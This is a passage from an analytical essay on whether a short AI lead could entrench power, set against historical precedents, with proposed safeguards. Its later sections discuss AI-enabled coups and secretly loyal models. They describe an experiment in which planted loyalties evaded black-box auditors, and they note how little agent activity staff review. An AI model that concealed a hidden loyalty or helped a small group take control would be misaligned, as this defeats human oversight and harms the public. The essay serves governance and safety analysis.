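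Trade weakens the argument. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, and the countries that produce the rest could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country would therefore need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. Davidson thinks an AI lead might raise the United States' share above half, and that the United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

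Davidson is most convinced by the objection that technology spreads. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn a lot by helping, for example, German manufacturers build better robots. The robots would then be in Germany, where others could study and copy them. To stop this, the American government would have to forbid sales that made its own companies richer.

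Davidson concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the world only with a large, well-coordinated effort to block the spread of technology. A small group might do this by staging a coup and using obedient AI to run the government and much of the economy, which would let it forbid sales that spread the technology. In that case the group would need to control the state before its economic lead could compound, so it could not use a compounding lead to take control. Davidson considers it less likely that a single company could outgrow the world, but still "strikingly plausible".

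In the discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* on the forum LessWrong, a commenter replying to Davidson disputes the objection about copying. The commenter argues that leaks and spying depend on people. If AI did all the research inside a company, no employee would know the important secrets, and it might be easier to stop AI systems from leaking than a whole industry of engineers. The commenter thinks a head start of some years would certainly be enough, and months might be, unless there were a physical attack or a very strict trade embargo.

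That may be right about secret methods, but it doesn't address Davidson's German robots. A developer can hide how it designed a product much more easily than it can hide a product it has sold. An insider group that sold nothing could keep its secrets but would lack the income that funds the hardware loop in Sytsma's model.

#### Anthropic's case for a lead of one to two years

Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. It describes the American lead at the time as "at least several months". In its hopeful scenario, a major advance that American companies release in 2028 would not be available in China until 2029 or 2030.

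Anthropic argues that "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage". Developers find better algorithms by running experiments, and more chips allow more experiments. AI will also do more of the research itself, which takes chips too. Anthropic cites an analysis that found Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

Anthropic and Abiri explain differently why Chinese models have stayed close despite a large shortage of chips. Abiri takes this as a sign that AI spreads however hard the leader tries to contain it. Anthropic attributes the narrow gap to smuggled chips, data centres in other countries, and distillation through thousands of fraudulent accounts. It wants the government to close these routes and expects the lead to grow once they are closed.

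Anthropic has a commercial interest in this, since stricter rules on distillation would also protect it from cheaper competitors. But its evidence about chips is fairly good, because executives at leading Chinese developers have described the shortage as a major constraint. Its evidence that closing the routes would add as much as a year or two to the lead is weaker. The paper is also about a lead between countries. American developers would all have the same access to chips and would still compete with one another, so a national lead of two years could leave each company only weeks ahead of the next.

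### Measurements that would separate the two

A follower's lag in months can stay the same while the difference in capability grows. Suppose the follower is always seven months behind. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every seven months, the leader's AI can handle tasks twice as long as the follower's. If progress speeds up and the length doubles every two months, the leader's AI can handle tasks about 11 times as long. Anyone tracking the race would need to report both the lag and the difference in capability.

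They would also need a measure with no best possible score, such as the length of task a model completes at a fixed success rate. The perplexity scores that OpenAI's chief scientist proposed publishing cannot fall below a limit set by the unavoidable part of the loss, so two developers' scores could move closer together while the gap between what their models can do widened. Reporting the ratio between their avoidable losses would solve this problem, although researchers can only estimate the unavoidable part.

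The most important number to estimate is λx, which depends on how much a better model speeds up research on the next one. OpenAI's figures show how much work its agents do, but not how much sooner its next model will be ready as a result. A developer could measure this by giving its newest private model to a random half of its research teams, letting the others use the best public model, and comparing their progress after three months. If the teams with the private model were only slightly faster, having a lead would do little to widen it. If they were twice as fast, rivals would have to copy very quickly to keep up.

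Sytsma's β needs a similar test because, in web search at least, extra user data seems to have improved results only slightly. Developers could train otherwise identical models with and without what they learn from customers' use, and measure the difference.

A change in the rules on chips or distillation would test Anthropic's explanation against Abiri's. Two years after the government closed the routes Anthropic describes, Abiri would look right if Chinese developers were still only several months behind, and Anthropic would if the lag had grown to a year or more. Unreleased models offer another test because outsiders can't distil them. If rivals take just as long to match a private model as a public one, distillation can't be what keeps them close.

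Fogelson and colleagues single out revenue because a leader can keep outspending its rivals only if larger models keep earning enough to pay for themselves. If cheaper models become good enough for nearly everything customers do, the leader's income and chip budget will stop growing with its compute. An insider group might still find uses for a better model that no customer would pay for, but it would have to persuade someone other than customers to fund the next one.

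## Which positions a short AI lead could secure

A six-month lead would be shorter than any in the historical cases, and a 24-month lead would be about half as long as the American atomic monopoly.

| Case | Length of the lead | Time to build the position | Whose consent it needed | How long it lasted after the lead | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British machinery bans | Decades | No position | Parliament, artisans, shippers | – | – |
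| Bell telephone | About 14 years | 27 years after the patents expired | States, Congress, many independents | 63 years from 1921 | Microwave radio and an antitrust suit |
| Google's defaults | Since about 2000, partly intact | 2 to 5 years | Browser developers, phone makers, carriers | Not yet tested | Still in place, with court limits |
| Crypto AG | Shaky from the early 1950s | 20 years | The founder and West German intelligence | 48 years of ownership, while the NSA stayed ahead | Public research and cheap software |
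| Dual_EC_DRBG | Unclear | Unclear | NIST and software companies | About 8 years as a standard | Published research and leaked documents |
| Airline licences | A head start of about 12 years | About 2 years | Congress | 40 years | A vote in Congress |
| Venice's Great Council | Centuries | 37 years | Majorities of the Council | About 250 years | Napoleon's army |
| Atomic monopoly | 4 years | 23 years, to the 1968 treaty | The Soviet Union, then most other states | 58 years so far, shared with four others | Still in place |
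| IMF veto | Economic lead, much smaller since 1945 | About a year of negotiation | 44 governments | Not fully tested after 80 years | Still in place |

Google's defaults, the airlines' licences and the IMF veto took fairly little time to secure. In each case the people who had to agree got something they wanted. Apple got a search engine for its browser and later a share of the revenue, Congress got a remedy for an industry in financial trouble, and the IMF's other founders got access to dollars. In most of the slower cases, someone who could refuse did. Venice's doge and his supporters outvoted the families that wanted to close the Council, Friedman's superiors twice rejected his plan for Hagelin, and Stalin would not give up the bomb. Faster work would have shortened few of these delays. Bell may be an exception, because it spent years putting up lines and exchanges.

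How a position ended depended largely on who could change the rule behind it. The airlines had no votes in Congress, and Congress took their protection away. Venice's nobles could block any change to their own voting rules, as the United States still can at the IMF, and nobody has outvoted either of them. Google's defaults and Crypto AG also needed upkeep. Google has to keep paying for its defaults, and Crypto AG's owners had to keep their codebreakers ahead of the customers, so either position would weaken if its holder fell behind.

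### What AI labour can speed up

AI can analyze, draft and write software in a fraction of the time people need, but voting, construction and building trust may take as long as ever. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) describes the same problem inside AI companies. A process can't go faster than its slowest stage, and Anthropic found that its Claude sessions spent around 80% of their time waiting for a person.

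Suppose that a position normally takes 12 months to obtain, and that AI does the desk work ten times as fast.

| Desk work without AI | Waiting for other people | Total time with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 3 months | 3.9 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 6.6 months |
| 3 months | 9 months | 9.3 months |

A six-month lead would be long enough to secure only the position in the top row. Speeding up the AI further would hardly help with the position in the bottom row, because nine months of waiting would remain.

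The developers have plenty of this labour. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. By November, OpenAI's research organisation was getting 5.7 workdays from agents for every day a person worked, up from 3.1 in mid-August. According to Pistillo and colleagues, people still set the broad direction of research and make decisions such as whether to release a model. An insider group that used the agents for its own purposes would therefore be working among colleagues, but they see very little of what the agents do. Anthropic's staff read roughly one in a million records of agent activity, or fewer.

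Waiting for a licence can take most of a year. SpaceX applied on 30 January 2026 to launch up to a million satellites that would serve as data centres, according to a notice from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC, 2026), which licenses radio frequencies in the United States. The FCC granted approval 299 days later, on 25 November (Smith, 2026, *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*). Astronomers and others objected, and the FCC replied that effects on astronomy and the environment were outside its jurisdiction. Better AI could have helped SpaceX write the application and answer the objections, but it could not have made the commission decide.

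Construction will take much longer. SpaceX has to launch one satellite by November 2033, a tenth of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. A company can therefore get a licence within a year and spend the next 14 years building what it covers. This makes licences more useful to the holder of a short lead than the pace of construction would suggest.

### Six months and 24 months

In this section's scenario, an insider group has sole use of a model that can do nearly all desk work, and laws, competitors and the public are otherwise as they were in late 2026. The mechanisms below run from most to least feasible.

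| Mechanism | What AI labour shortens | What may keep its own pace | Within 6 months | Within 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seats and votes in the developer | Drafting, legal analysis | Consent of directors and investors | Feasible | Feasible |
| Scarce assets | Valuing assets, negotiating | Construction, power supply | By contract or purchase | Some new building |
| Supplier control | Software, adapting products | Security checks, budgets, trust | By extending existing contracts | Plausible |
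| Regulation | Drafting rules, answering comments | Hearings, votes, lawsuits | Unlikely | Possible |
| Standards | Specifications, software | Adoption by rivals | Unlikely | Possible, but worth little |
| Network effects | Building the product | Users joining and staying | Unlikely | Uncertain |
| International governing bodies | Drafting, translation | Ratification | No | Perhaps a temporary agreement |

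**Seats and votes in the developer.** Only a few people have to agree to grant these, and they may be able to do so in days. In 2023 OpenAI's staff got their dismissed chief executive back in less than a week. Investors who fear losing the members of a group with a lead may also give them extra votes. Anthropic's founders already have extra votes, and they didn't need a large lead over their rivals to get them. Only this mechanism in the table gives a position to insiders instead of to a company or state.

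**Scarce assets.** Money can quickly buy compute that already exists. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* estimates that pooling several companies' existing chips would roughly triple the compute available for the largest training runs. But chip factories and their equipment take a long time to build, so Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, which have essential parts of that industry, would keep considerable bargaining power during a short lead.

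Building enough new industry to dominate the rest of the world is much harder. Forethought puts the world's stock of productive physical capital at about $400 trillion. If a company had $1 trillion in factories and robots that could reproduce themselves every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. Davidson expects a doubling time of about a year once AI matches people at all work. At that rate, the company would have about $1.4 trillion after six months and $4 trillion after 24, which is 1% of what everyone else has now. Davidson later wrote that faster doubling is more plausible if the starting point is after AI has rapidly improved its own software. A 24-month lead would still be too short unless the doubling time fell below about three months.

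**Supplier control.** A government can sign a contract within six months, particularly with a company it already buys from, but it takes longer to become dependent on that company. Officials have to move data, train staff and approve systems for secret work, which makes it hard to change supplier later. In 24 months, a developer with a much better model might become hard to replace in a few agencies. If rivals then caught up, this dependence would last longer than officials' admiration for the company's models.

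**Regulation.** The airlines had to lobby for about two years, during a depression that made Congress receptive. An agency can sometimes act without Congress, as the SEC did when it recognised the three leading credit-rating agencies. A developer that wants something similar within 24 months would have a better chance working with a regulator that is already writing rules than seeking a new law. A serious AI accident could speed up either process.

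**Standards.** AI could now write a specification and the software for it in days, but that would not make rivals more willing to depend on a standard a competitor controls. A company that gives its standard away, as Anthropic did with the Model Context Protocol after 13 months, secures little lasting advantage from it.

**Network effects.** AI can build a messaging service or a marketplace quickly, but people join one to reach others, who must also decide to join. ChatGPT attracted users extremely quickly but still lost its majority of the assistant market within four years. A developer could buy a company that already has a network, although competition authorities might take a year or more to approve a large purchase.

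**International governing bodies.** The countries that founded Intelsat, which built the first global communications satellite network, started with interim agreements. Negotiations for permanent agreements began after five years, and the permanent agreements took effect four years later. Forethought thinks the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. A state with a 24-month lead might get a similar interim agreement. An insider group could not get one without a state acting on its behalf.

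The top and bottom of this ranking are fairly certain, because they follow from how many independent parties have to agree. The order in the middle is much less certain. A crisis could move regulation above supplier control, and a purchase could move network effects above it too. Scarce assets would rank lower for an insider group that kept its model secret and so had no sales revenue to pay for them.

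### Exclusive access and secret loyalties

Some of the positions people worry about most have no close precedent. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could let a very small group seize control of a state, even an established democracy. Anyone who seizes power today needs soldiers, officials and workers to obey, and they can refuse. AI that could do their jobs would remove that restraint.

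One danger they describe is exclusive access, in which a few executives or officials have far stronger AI than anyone else. They assume AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, cyber offence, strategy and persuasion. In April 2025 they considered this far beyond existing systems. Unreleased models have since found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet, so at least the cyber part looks closer. However, several of the routes to a coup assume that armies no longer consist mostly of people, which is not yet the case.

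A group with exclusive access to powerful AI loses its lead when others get similar AI. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson says the strategic advantage depends on denying opponents AI of similar power. To keep an advantage after others catch up, the group would have to use its access to gain something else, such as control of a government. Davidson thinks AI makes it a good deal more plausible that an elected leader will dismantle the checks on their own power, as happened in Venezuela. Such a leader already has legal authority over the state, while a group inside a company would need the leader's help or have to overcome the state's resistance.

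A secret loyalty could last longer because it stays in the system after the customer has bought it. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* gives three conditions for one to do catastrophic harm. The loyalty must work as its creator intended, the AI must be able to conceal it, and the AI must be capable and well placed enough to act on it. According to the essay, the first condition is nearly met and the second is the least certain. The third would be met earliest through automated AI research, because a disloyal system that builds its own successors could pass the loyalty on.

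*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes an experiment on concealment in which Lamerton and Roger gave open models narrow loyalties that took effect only under specific conditions. Under realistic conditions, auditors who could test the models only from outside could not tell them from ordinary ones. Asking the models directly never revealed the loyalties, even when the auditors knew roughly what to look for. A coup would need a much broader loyalty, in which a model looks for ways to serve its principal in every situation, and nobody has yet shown that current methods can produce one.

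A secret loyalty might not survive once several developers have equally good models, because customers could then ask one company's model to check another's. A person who has corrupted one company's models is unlikely to have corrupted every company's, so the models would probably disagree when it mattered. The essay on secretly loyal AIs also points out that the number of people a model might secretly serve is limited. It counts about 25 who deserve the closest attention, and 500 to 2,000 including everyone at the developers with access to training. Auditors can test for loyalty to each of them.

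These defences work poorly while one developer is far ahead, which is more likely than not to happen, according to the essay. The danger is greatest if a government installs the leading developer's AI throughout its army during that time. By the time a rival's model can check that AI, the loyal systems may control the people who would order the check.

### Institutions that AI enforces

A position normally depends on people who keep enforcing it, and those people die, change their minds or take bribes. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that AI could remove this weakness. The builders of an institution could store its goals in an AI system and keep exact copies in many places. If the working systems' goals drifted, the institution could start an original copy and ask it to rule on a disputed case. According to the paper, such an institution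 could pursue almost any goal for millions of years.

Their argument depends on AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person, and on designers who know how to give it the goals they intend, which alignment researchers have not yet worked out. The institution also needs unchallenged economic and military power, or the agreement of most of those who have such power. The authors claim only that this would be feasible, and leave open how likely anyone is to do it.

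An insider group with a short lead would not start with power of that kind, but Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, suggests that it might not need to. Rulers who can secure their power for 10 years might use that time to secure it for another 20, and then for another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

The idea depends on each extension being longer than the last. Suppose that rulers have a 90% chance of surviving each period. If every period lasts ten years, they have about a 35% chance of lasting a century. If the first period lasts ten years and each later one is twice as long as the one before, they have the same chance of surviving ten periods, which now add up to more than 10,000 years. Venice's nobles did something similar on a smaller scale when they made the rule of 1297 permanent a year later and then tightened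 it for another 25. But the nobles already had the Council's votes when they began. A group with a six-month lead would need to secure its first ten years by some ordinary means, and judging by the earlier mechanisms, this would be the hard part.

Countries could also use AI to enforce treaties that would otherwise fail. The Baruch Plan, for example, failed partly because neither side trusted the other. Each side would need to understand the other's AI well enough to know that it would uphold the treaty, which nobody can do yet. Even an agreement that was good for both countries could be a mistake if it left no way to change the terms.

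### Claims in space

Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. Forethought argues that a country could use a temporary AI lead to take control of much of the rest, and would keep it after other countries caught up technologically. A country with 90% of the world's output would eventually lose its lead on Earth as progress slowed and others copied it. If it had claimed 90% of the solar system's resources in the meantime, it could remain nine times as rich as everyone else combined.

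It is less clear that a country with 60% of economic output could take more than 60% of the resources. Other countries would see what was happening and try to stop it or claim their own share. MacAskill thinks other star systems might be much easier to defend than to attack, in which case whoever arrived first could keep them indefinitely. Reaching them at near light speed would take only as much energy as the Sun emits in minutes or hours, but nobody can collect more than a tiny fraction of what the Sun emits.

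All this depends on AI that can run mines and factories in space without people, machines that can reproduce themselves, and cheap launches. SpaceX told the FCC that its million satellites would be a first step towards a civilisation that could use the Sun's full power. The FCC's approval covers radio frequencies and orbits near the Earth, and gives SpaceX no ownership of anything in space. The first launch is due as late as 2033, so even this modest project could easily outlast a 24-month lead. A lead in 2027 would matter for space mainly through the rules governments wrote while it lasted.

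### Can rivals undo a position with the same AI?

When rivals reach parity, their AI will be able to do the same legal, programming and strategic work that helped the leader build its position. It will be able to search a contract for loopholes, write competing software and prepare a lawsuit in days. This is a serious problem for positions made of software or information. It matters less for those that rest on a legal right, such as a four-year contract for chips, because analyzing a contract faster doesn't shorten its term.

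Fast progress in the last few months could also make parity less complete than it looks. If the leader used its advantage to take most of the available chips, a rival with an equally good model could run far fewer copies of it. A commenter on Forethought's essay adds that a country well ahead in AI would be much harder to hack, which might stop rivals from reaching parity by stealing its models. That protection lasts only while the leader's defence stays ahead, and rivals could also catch up without stealing models.

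#### Cheaper switching

AI also makes it easier for customers to switch suppliers. Suppose a bank needs 2,000 hours of programming at $100 an hour to switch, plus $100,000 for testing and staff training, for a total of $300,000. If AI cuts the programming cost by 95%, the total falls to $110,000. Most of that is the cost of making sure the new system can be trusted, which AI may reduce more slowly.

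An AI assistant could also help consumers by comparing search engines for people who never think about changing the default, and using the best one for each question. It could keep accounts on several social networks or marketplaces, as the banks of Louisville kept two telephones. If nearly everyone did this, the largest network would have a much smaller advantage.

But if people let an AI assistant choose their search engine, shops and bank, the default that matters will be the assistant itself, and its developer may be able to sell recommendations as Apple sold default placement. A network can also block other companies' assistants. AI probably lowers the switching costs that protect older software companies more than those that could protect AI developers, because an assistant that has worked with someone for years may be hard to replace with a new one.

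#### Revoked rights

A government that grants a licence can usually suspend or withdraw it, as the Swiss government did with Crypto AG's export licence. Positions that depend on officials' goodwill are therefore risky for an insider group, which could lose its security clearances even faster than a licence.

Courts and legislatures tend to be slower. The Justice Department sued Google in 2020, and six years later the appeals court had not yet heard the case. An insider group with a 24-month lead might use a position and move on to a stronger one before anyone took the first away. Positions also get harder to revoke once the state depends on the company. A government might hesitate to punish a supplier whose AI runs its tax system, even if the law allows it.

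The most durable positions in the table belonged to holders who could block their own removal. Founders' votes come closest to giving this power inside a company, but the company still operates under laws that others can change. An insider group would have to control the state, or at least part of it, to have the kind of protection Venice's nobles had.

#### Cases that people remember

These cases can't show how often a leader succeeds, and they probably make success look more common than it is, because most of them are famous for a position that lasted. Plenty of industries must have asked for a law like the airlines' and got nothing, but few historians have written about them. The British machinery bans and the Baruch Plan failed, but they are famous too. Studies of first movers also made success look too common until Golder and Tellis looked for the first movers that had been forgotten.

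These omissions should distort the evidence about timing less. If a legislature takes two years to pass a law that an industry badly wants, it is unlikely to be quicker with the requests it turns down. The omissions might even hide some fast successes, because a secret position that was never exposed, as Crypto AG's nearly was, would not appear in any table.

### Safeguards and their deadlines

A safeguard has to be in place before the position it is meant to prevent, and for some positions that leaves little time.

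| Position | Safeguard | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Seats and votes in the developer | Independent directors, votes that lapse | While investors and staff can still refuse |
| Scarce assets | Reports on who uses compute, review of large purchases | Before the purchase |
| Supplier control | Several independent suppliers | Before one system becomes essential |
| Regulation | Expiry dates, equal tests for newcomers | When the law passes |
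| Standards | A neutral owner, published reasons for design choices | Before wide adoption |
| Network effects | Interconnection duties | Before one network has most users |
| International governing bodies | Temporary agreements | At the founding |
| Exclusive access | Shared access, records of use | From a model's first internal use |
| Secret loyalties | Audits, divided control of training | Before AI builds its successors alone |
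| AI-enforced institutions | Expiry dates, a human power to amend | Before enforcement begins |
| Claims in space | International approval of large claims | Before the first large claim |

**Shared access** can stop short of releasing everything to the public. Forethought recommends sharing strategic advice widely, giving cyber capabilities first to the people who defend important systems, and having several government bodies oversee military capabilities. The risk of a coup is greatest when only one person or group has a capability, but giving it to everyone helps terrorists and foreign enemies, so a moderate number of trusted users is probably best for the most dangerous capabilities. Patel's proposal to release a model publicly before it builds its successor would go further.

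Buying from several suppliers protects a government only if the suppliers are independent. If three companies all build their products on one developer's model, those products could share the same hidden loyalty, and an army that bought from all three would in practice have one supplier. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recommends that governments also get their testing tools from a source other than the company they are testing.

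**Interconnection duties** need broader terms than the Kingsbury Commitment's. A useful duty for AI might let customers move an assistant's records of their business to another developer, and let any assistant that meets a security standard use a dominant network. Regulators will find this easier to require before a company's profits depend on refusing.

**Expiry dates** shift the burden of winning a majority from a rule's opponents to its supporters. The airlines kept their protection for 40 years because reformers had to assemble a majority to end it. Forethought notes that Thomas Jefferson thought every law should lapse after 19 years. Under that rule, the Act of 1938 would have expired in 1957, and the airlines would have needed a new majority to keep it. An expiry date would have a more drastic effect at the IMF. If renewing the voting rules took 85% of the votes, any group with more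 than 15% could end them.

If AI speeds up events, 19 years might be far too long. MacAskill suggests that a law could instead expire after the world has done a certain amount of computing. That amount would be hard to measure, and a short calendar period is simpler. Expiry dates would also end laws that protect people from a dangerous technology, along with laws that protect a company. Legislators could set expiry dates only for the provisions that give existing firms an advantage, unless renewed, and leave the safety tests in force.

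**Audits for hidden loyalties** require much more access than outsiders normally get. Auditors would need to examine the model's internal workings, its training data and the code behind it. Forethought also wants different teams to control different stages of training, and a digital fingerprint of each finished model so that others can detect changes to it. These rules must also bind the chief executive, since senior people have the best opportunity to corrupt a model. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that public scrutiny and market pressure might deal with loyalties a company admits to, but that hidden ones need technical defences.

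These audits may need to begin soon. Pistillo and colleagues report that frontier developers expect AI to start building its successors without human involvement in 2027 or 2028. Until then, an executive who wanted a disloyal model would probably need help from engineers, any of whom could object, but afterwards the executive might need only the AI. An audit that began later would also have to establish that none of the earlier models that trained and tested the new ones had been disloyal.

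Someone powerful enough could remove many of these safeguards, but Forethought argues that some are hard for one party to remove alone, such as terms in a contract between a company and a government. Many people who would take power if it were easy may also never make a determined plan to get it. These points apply less to rules for space, where no company has a large claim to defend yet and few officials think the question is urgent. Forethought suggests adding a clause to ordinary space laws that would make any claim beyond the solar system depend on international agreement. Hardly anyone has a reason to oppose such a clause today, which is a good reason to add it now.
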